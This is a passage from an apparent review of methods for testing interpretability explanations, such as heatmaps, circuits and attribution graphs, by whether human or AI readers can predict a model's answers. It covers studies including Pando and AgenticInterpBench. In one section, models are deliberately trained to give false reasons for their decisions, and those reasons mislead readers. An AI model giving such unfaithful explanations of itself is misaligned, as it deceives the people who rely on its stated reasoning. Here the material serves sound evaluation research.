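*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared people's accuracy with faithfulness scores for real explanation methods, which none of the studies described so far did. It covered six methods that produce heatmaps of images. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. The tasks used images of huskies and wolves, which the model told apart by the background; two families of leaves; and two species of fox that the model often confused.

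Participants studied 15 images in three sessions, with the model's label and a heatmap for each. After each session, they predicted the labels of seven new images without heatmaps. One comparison group never saw heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the model. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. The table gives the scores for three of the six methods and the irrelevant heatmaps.

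| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Irrelevant to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps helped on the leaf and husky tasks, though the best method for the leaves was among the worst for the huskies. No method clearly helped on the fox task.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the pixels each heatmap marked as most important and recorded how far the model's score for its answer fell. This measure was only weakly related to usefulness, and the relationship was possibly negative. On the tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Baer and colleagues cite two other studies of image heatmaps in which faithfulness scores also did not match how well people performed.

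### Why might a faithful heatmap fail to help?

The faithfulness score may be inaccurate. It depends on what replaces the removed pixels, just as a circuit's score depends on the ablation, and it is biased towards methods that use the same replacement internally. If the score ranks heatmaps wrongly, its weak link with usefulness is little evidence about faithfulness itself.

Readers may also struggle with a faithful heatmap because it is too complex. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the results for the leaves were unclear, and complexity couldn't explain the failure with the foxes.

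Their preferred explanation is that heatmaps show which parts of an image the model uses but not which features it detects there. A reader may learn that a fox's ears matter without learning whether their width or their shape separates the species. They support this with the finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. For the two fox species, these regions looked very similar under every method. But this is a correlation across six methods and three tasks, and the tasks also differed in the model, the images and what people already knew.

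Baer and colleagues point out that the methods differed in the appearance and complexity of their heatmaps as well as in faithfulness, and that their faithfulness scores were often close together. When Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighting, large errors reduced accuracy, but about 50 people per group were too few to settle whether a 15 percent shift mattered. The null result is therefore compatible with faithfulness having a real effect that the comparison could not detect.

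An explanation key would have narrowed the possibilities. A heatmap of one image doesn't imply a label for another, so the examiner would first have to state the rule the heatmap was supposed to teach, such as "snow in the background means wolf", and then mark readers' answers against both that rule and the model's labels.

### What carries over to circuits?

None of these experiments tested readers of a circuit or an attribution graph. The closest evidence for a prose description of the IOI procedure comes from the alien rules. Readers are given the rule in both cases, so those with enough time should make few mistakes on simple items and more on counterfactual ones. The score of 0.690 with correct heatmaps is a poor guide to how they would do, because those participants had to discover the rule themselves.

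Attribution graphs have more in common with the heatmaps and the eight-feature price model. Even a simplified graph has many parts, and a label such as "say 'during'" identifies a feature but doesn't specify exactly when it is active. Readers may therefore be overwhelmed, or may see which parts matter without knowing what activates them. The experiments make both problems plausible for graphs but can't show how common they would be.

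An overlap of 70 percent on a curve has no equivalent in a circuit's normalised score or a graph's completeness score, so an examiner can't use the apparent threshold in the heatmap experiment to decide how faithful a circuit needs to be.

Another difference is that people can use prior knowledge with IOI sentences, but had none to use with invented aliens and random curves. Readers of circuit explanations may also have trouble with terms such as "attention head", while the experiments with lay people used no comparable terms.

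These experiments are least relevant to questions about interventions. Their counterfactual questions changed a fact about an alien, a word in a review or the wording of a question, but not the mechanism. To predict what GPT-2 small would do without its Name Mover Heads, a reader has to imagine a different mechanism, and the experiments did not measure how well people can do that.

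## Can planted mechanisms and AI readers show where the fault lies?

In the experiments with people, it was hard to say what an explanation left out, because nobody knows the full mechanism of a naturally trained network. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to follow a rule they chose. A person can also answer only a few dozen items before tiring, so researchers can use a program or a language model as the reader instead and run the same test thousands of times.

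### Models with a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. In one scenario, the input describes a car in ten fields, such as year, price and colour, and the model outputs whether to buy it. One tree gives yes for any car from 2010 or earlier, while others test up to four fields in turn. They drew the trees at random, so knowing about cars does not help a reader guess them. They kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95 percent of validation inputs, so a reader who knew the tree would predict nearly every answer correctly.

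The readers, which were also language models, did not see the tree. They saw ten inputs with the model's answers and predicted its answers to 90 more. Most also received one kind of evidence about the same ten inputs:

- stated reasons = the first ten tokens the model writes after "yes, because" or "no, because"
- gradients = how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the words for each field
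- relevance patching = a refinement of gradients that traces the answer back through the network by different rules
- logit lens = the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at each layer
- sparse autoencoder features = units that tend to correspond to concepts, each with a short label
- attribution graph = the kind of graph that Ameisen and colleagues build

A third of the models had learned to give true reasons for their answers, a third gave false reasons based on fields their tree did not use, and a third had no training in giving reasons. The table shows readers' average prediction accuracy, in percent.

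| Evidence besides the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

True reasons helped readers more than any tool did. False reasons lowered accuracy slightly, and readers who saw them named fields from the false rule more often than chance. Readers given true reasons were still wrong on almost a fifth of the items, perhaps because a rule with several conditions may not fit in ten tokens. Among the tools, only relevance patching and gradients helped consistently.

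The planted tree determines the model's answers but not how it computes them. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the trained network contains a tree, so researchers can use these models to test predictions of outputs but not claims about particular components.

### Writing the rule and applying it

Each reader in this experiment was a pair of agents. GPT-5.1 studied the examples and the tool's output and wrote a rule in plain English. GPT-4.1 then saw only that rule and applied it to each new input. The written rule records what GPT-5.1 understood, so an examiner can tell whether a prediction was wrong because the tool didn't identify the right fields, GPT-5.1 missed what the tool showed, or GPT-4.1 misapplied a good rule.

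GPT-5.1 made the second kind of mistake on a model whose tree used drivetrain, horsepower and colour. The tool ranked those three fields highest, with horsepower second. GPT-5.1 wrote that the model outputs yes only for white cars with front-wheel drive, and predictions based on that rule were 75 percent accurate. Since the tool had ranked horsepower so high, leaving it out was the reader's error. However, the prompt had told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed, and that instruction may be more to blame for the omission than GPT-5.1's reading of the ranking.

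An examiner could measure the third kind of mistake by turning each written rule into a program and comparing the program's answers with GPT-4.1's. Zhong and colleagues do not report this error rate, but a follow-up, *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), suggests that it is low for simple rules. Wang and colleagues ran the pair five times on the model that answers yes to cars from 2010 or earlier. In every run, GPT-5.1 found the rule and GPT-4.1 applied it correctly to all 90 new inputs, which makes 450 answers in total. GPT-4.1 might do worse with complicated rules, such as one that GPT-5.1 wrote in another run, which said that the model answers yes if an odd number of three conditions hold.

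Zhong and colleagues also compared the fields in each written rule with those in the tree. For models with four-field trees and no training in giving reasons, 81 percent of the fields readers named were correct with relevance patching, compared with 50 percent with only the examples. Yet prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, and a reader who knows which fields matter still has to work out the threshold or value at each one.

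### Was the information there?

One way to find out whether readers missed something is to train a program to do their task. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a machine-learning model on the same information that study participants would see, paired with the correct answers, and measure its accuracy on new examples. If the model succeeds where people fail, the information was there and people did not extract it.

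If the trained reader also fails, the explanation is more likely to be at fault, but the reader could also have had too few training examples or lack background knowledge that a person would bring. Success doesn't prove that the explanation is accurate either. A trained program can learn to exploit patterns that no person would notice, such as the random punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, and so predict well from an explanation that contains nothing true about how the model works.

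*Pando* includes a program that serves a similar purpose but needs no training. It generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts the output for each new input by a vote among the rest. Its design assumes that the hidden rule is a tree, which is information the language models lack. On models with no training in giving reasons, it scored 77.1 percent, only two points more than the language models with the same examples. Most of the language models' errors in that condition therefore came from having too few examples, not from misinterpreting them.

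Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the tools' outputs contained the information readers needed. For 80 of the car models, they calculated a score for each of five fields from each tool's output. They then asked how much of the variation in these scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the tree used it.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the tree used it |
|---|---|---|---|
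| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Logit lens scores varied mostly because the model favours some field names over others, whether or not it uses those fields. Relevance patching mostly picked out the fields that affected the answer. When one model's tree used a given field and another's did not, relevance patching scored the field higher in the first model about 90 percent of the time. Logit lens and autoencoder features did so about 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

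The readers of those last two tools therefore probably failed because the outputs contained little useful information. But the autoencoder scores measure how often feature labels mention a field, so they would miss information in any other form.

The breakdown does not cover attribution graphs. These graphs were so large that the researchers cut them to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit. The experiment cannot show whether readers did badly because the graphs lacked the information, because the cut removed it, or because they couldn't find it in so much text.

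### Retraining the same rules

Planting a rule can also change the model in unintended ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that the original training had lowered the car models' scores on ordinary conversation to about 86 percent of the untrained model's. Retraining 80 of the models on the same trees with a different method largely reversed the drop.

After retraining, readers using the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in four measures of model quality accounted for a quarter of the variation in how much these readers' accuracy changed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can look uninformative partly because training damaged the model under study.

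The retraining study also showed how much a single AI reader can vary. On a model with a three-field tree, five runs with relevance patching produced five different rules, with accuracy from 47 to 87 percent. Wang, Bau and Wallace attribute this variation to the agent that writes the rule. If each run drew new examples, some of the variation came from the examples instead. For their main results, they ran every reader five times, dropped the best and worst scores, and averaged the other three.

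The number of fields in a tree was also a poor guide to its difficulty. The researchers chose the answers at the ends of the branches at random, so some tests in a tree had no effect on its answer. Half of the 20 two-field trees needed only one field. One three-field tree reduced to "yes if the car is used", and all nine kinds of reader recovered it perfectly. They averaged 63 percent on another tree that did need all three fields. An examiner who compared readers' scores on these two models without checking the trees could credit a clearer explanation for the higher score when the rule was just easier.

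### Circuits whose parts are known

To test claims about components, researchers need models in which they have planted the mechanism as well as the behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) provides AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 such small circuits. Earlier researchers had made each circuit by converting a short program into a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 small, and then retraining it so that its weights looked more natural while each component kept its function. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components to the program variables they implement and described each component's role.

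In one circuit, for example, the model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. For the input "x, a, x", the output is 1, then 1/2, then 2/3.

Khan and colleagues used the benchmark to test AI agents as writers of explanations, not as readers. The agents received a circuit with some inputs and outputs, formed hypotheses about each component, and tested those hypotheses by ablation and similar experiments. The agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly for 83 percent of the circuits, but its descriptions of the components earned only 59 percent of the available marks. Such an explanation can correctly describe what a circuit does but be wrong about how the circuit does it, as GPT-5's summary of the IOI circuit was.

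The same circuits would suit a comprehension test. An examiner could give one group the true description of the "x" circuit, another group a description without the averaging step, and a third the false claim that the model counts each "x". The program supplies the model's intended answers, so the examiner would know in advance which items each description would get wrong. Researchers have not yet run such a test. The circuits have only two components on average, so the results might not carry over to a circuit with 26 attention heads.

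### What AI readers gain from an explanation

Language models can also take the reader's place in tests of real explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used five to predict the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the five were also among the 18, so they sometimes predicted their own answers. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each predictor was given a question and a model's answer, and predicted that model's answer to a similar question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

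Explanations of a predictable model have less room to raise accuracy, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, which removed 9.55 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 35 percent. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

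Besides the explanation and the reader, the model can keep the normalised gain below 100 percent by answering the same question differently at different times. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would have a gain of 78 percent. The measured gain was 36 percent, so inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

A positive gain also does not prove that the explanation describes the model's own reasoning. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, readers kept about nine-tenths of the gain. The two models may have reasoned alike, or any sensible explanation may have helped. Without explanations, all five readers predicted too often that the answer would change. Explanations reduced this bias, which may account for some of the gain.

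### When every reader gives the same wrong answer

Testing several readers can sometimes show whether errors come from the explanation or from the reader, which testing one reader cannot. If an explanation implies the wrong answer, everyone who reads it correctly will make the same mistake, whereas careless readers of a correct explanation should make mistakes on different items.

Suppose five readers each read correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, and the explanation is wrong on 10 percent of two-option items. When the explanation is wrong, all five give the wrong answer with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. When it is right, the probability is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The explanation would therefore be wrong on more than 99.9 percent of the items that all five got wrong.

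Shared beliefs weaken this inference. Suppose that on 5 percent of the items where the explanation is right, all five readers hold a belief that leads them to ignore it. The explanation is then at fault for only about 57 percent of the unanimous errors, even though it has not changed.

Scattered answers are also ambiguous, because an explanation that omits something may produce errors that look like careless reading. When the explanation doesn't cover a test item, readers have to guess, and five readers guessing at random between two options will give a mix of answers 94 percent of the time.

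In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, all five predictors were wrong even with the explanations on about 6 to 15 percent of items, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 7.7 percent. Its predictors were wrong 18 percent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 2 items in 10,000, so the errors must have had some common cause.

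Sometimes the explanation was clearly responsible for the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

But the count of unanimous errors can include items that predictors had already gotten wrong before they saw the explanation. Some unanimous errors may have come from shared habits, such as expecting too many changes, or from an unusual answer by the model. Counting only items on which all five predictors switched from right to wrong would give stronger evidence against the explanations.

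Swapping explanations is a more direct test, because it keeps the readers and the item the same. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time there, while Claude's emphasised factors such as low salary and an entry-level job. In the second version of the case, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five readers predicted the model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's. The readers' beliefs about employees were the same both times, so the explanation must have made the difference.

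### Readers that do not need the explanation

The main objection to AI readers is that they can often answer without the explanation. In a study by Poché and colleagues, the AI readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets with no explanation and changed relatively few of their predictions when given one. The researchers suspect that the readers mostly solve the classification task themselves, but acknowledge that their results do not prove this.

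Three of the four AI readers also agreed with one another on about 85 percent of predictions. If shared knowledge produces that much agreement, we can learn little about the explanation from a mistake that all three make.

One way to remove this knowledge is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that readers have to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that deliberately revealed only the hidden name, for example by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based method. Once readers knew which class was which, they could classify the texts themselves, although the explanation contained no information about how the classifier decides.

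Poché and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- include more of the classifier's errors
- include a baseline that leaks the labels, to check whether leaking alone earns a high score
- use several AI readers, favour stronger ones, and report each one's results separately
- repeat the test enough times to give stable results, and report the size of each effect
- choose new or difficult tasks that readers cannot solve from prior knowledge

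The first remedy is not enough by itself. Classifier errors already made up half of their test, and readers still scored well because they made many of the same errors. The last remedy is more promising, since explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. *Pando* goes further by using random trees, which readers can't work out from prior knowledge.

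An AI reader may already know both the sentences used to study the IOI circuit and the circuit's published explanation. Khan and colleagues left two IOI tasks out of their benchmark because agents might remember the published findings. An examiner who uses this circuit anyway should include the reversed description and check that the AI reader's answers reverse with it.

### How far can AI readers stand in for people?

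AI readers are most useful for checking an explanation before people see it. If they predict well with the explanation, but badly without it or with a reversed version, it contains usable information. If several strong AI readers fail on the same items, the examiner should inspect those items and the explanation before recruiting human readers.

AI readers are less suitable for estimating how many people will misunderstand. An AI reader can multiply eight coefficients where a person might lose patience, and it can process far more of an attribution graph. It may also have biases that people do not share. None of the studies in this section gave people and AI readers the same items, so they cannot show how closely the two match.

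How much an explanation helps also depends on which AI reads it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from explanations and the other three gained 11 or 12, partly because the strongest already predicted well without them. The five agreed more on which models' explanations helped most, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. AI readers may therefore be a better guide to which of two explanations is more useful than to how much either will help a person.

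An examiner can check this by giving people a random sample of the items that the AI readers answered. If both groups find the same items hard and their answers change in the same way when the explanation is revised, the examiner can reasonably use the AI readers to test further versions. If the groups differ, the examiner needs people's answers to judge how well people understood the explanation.
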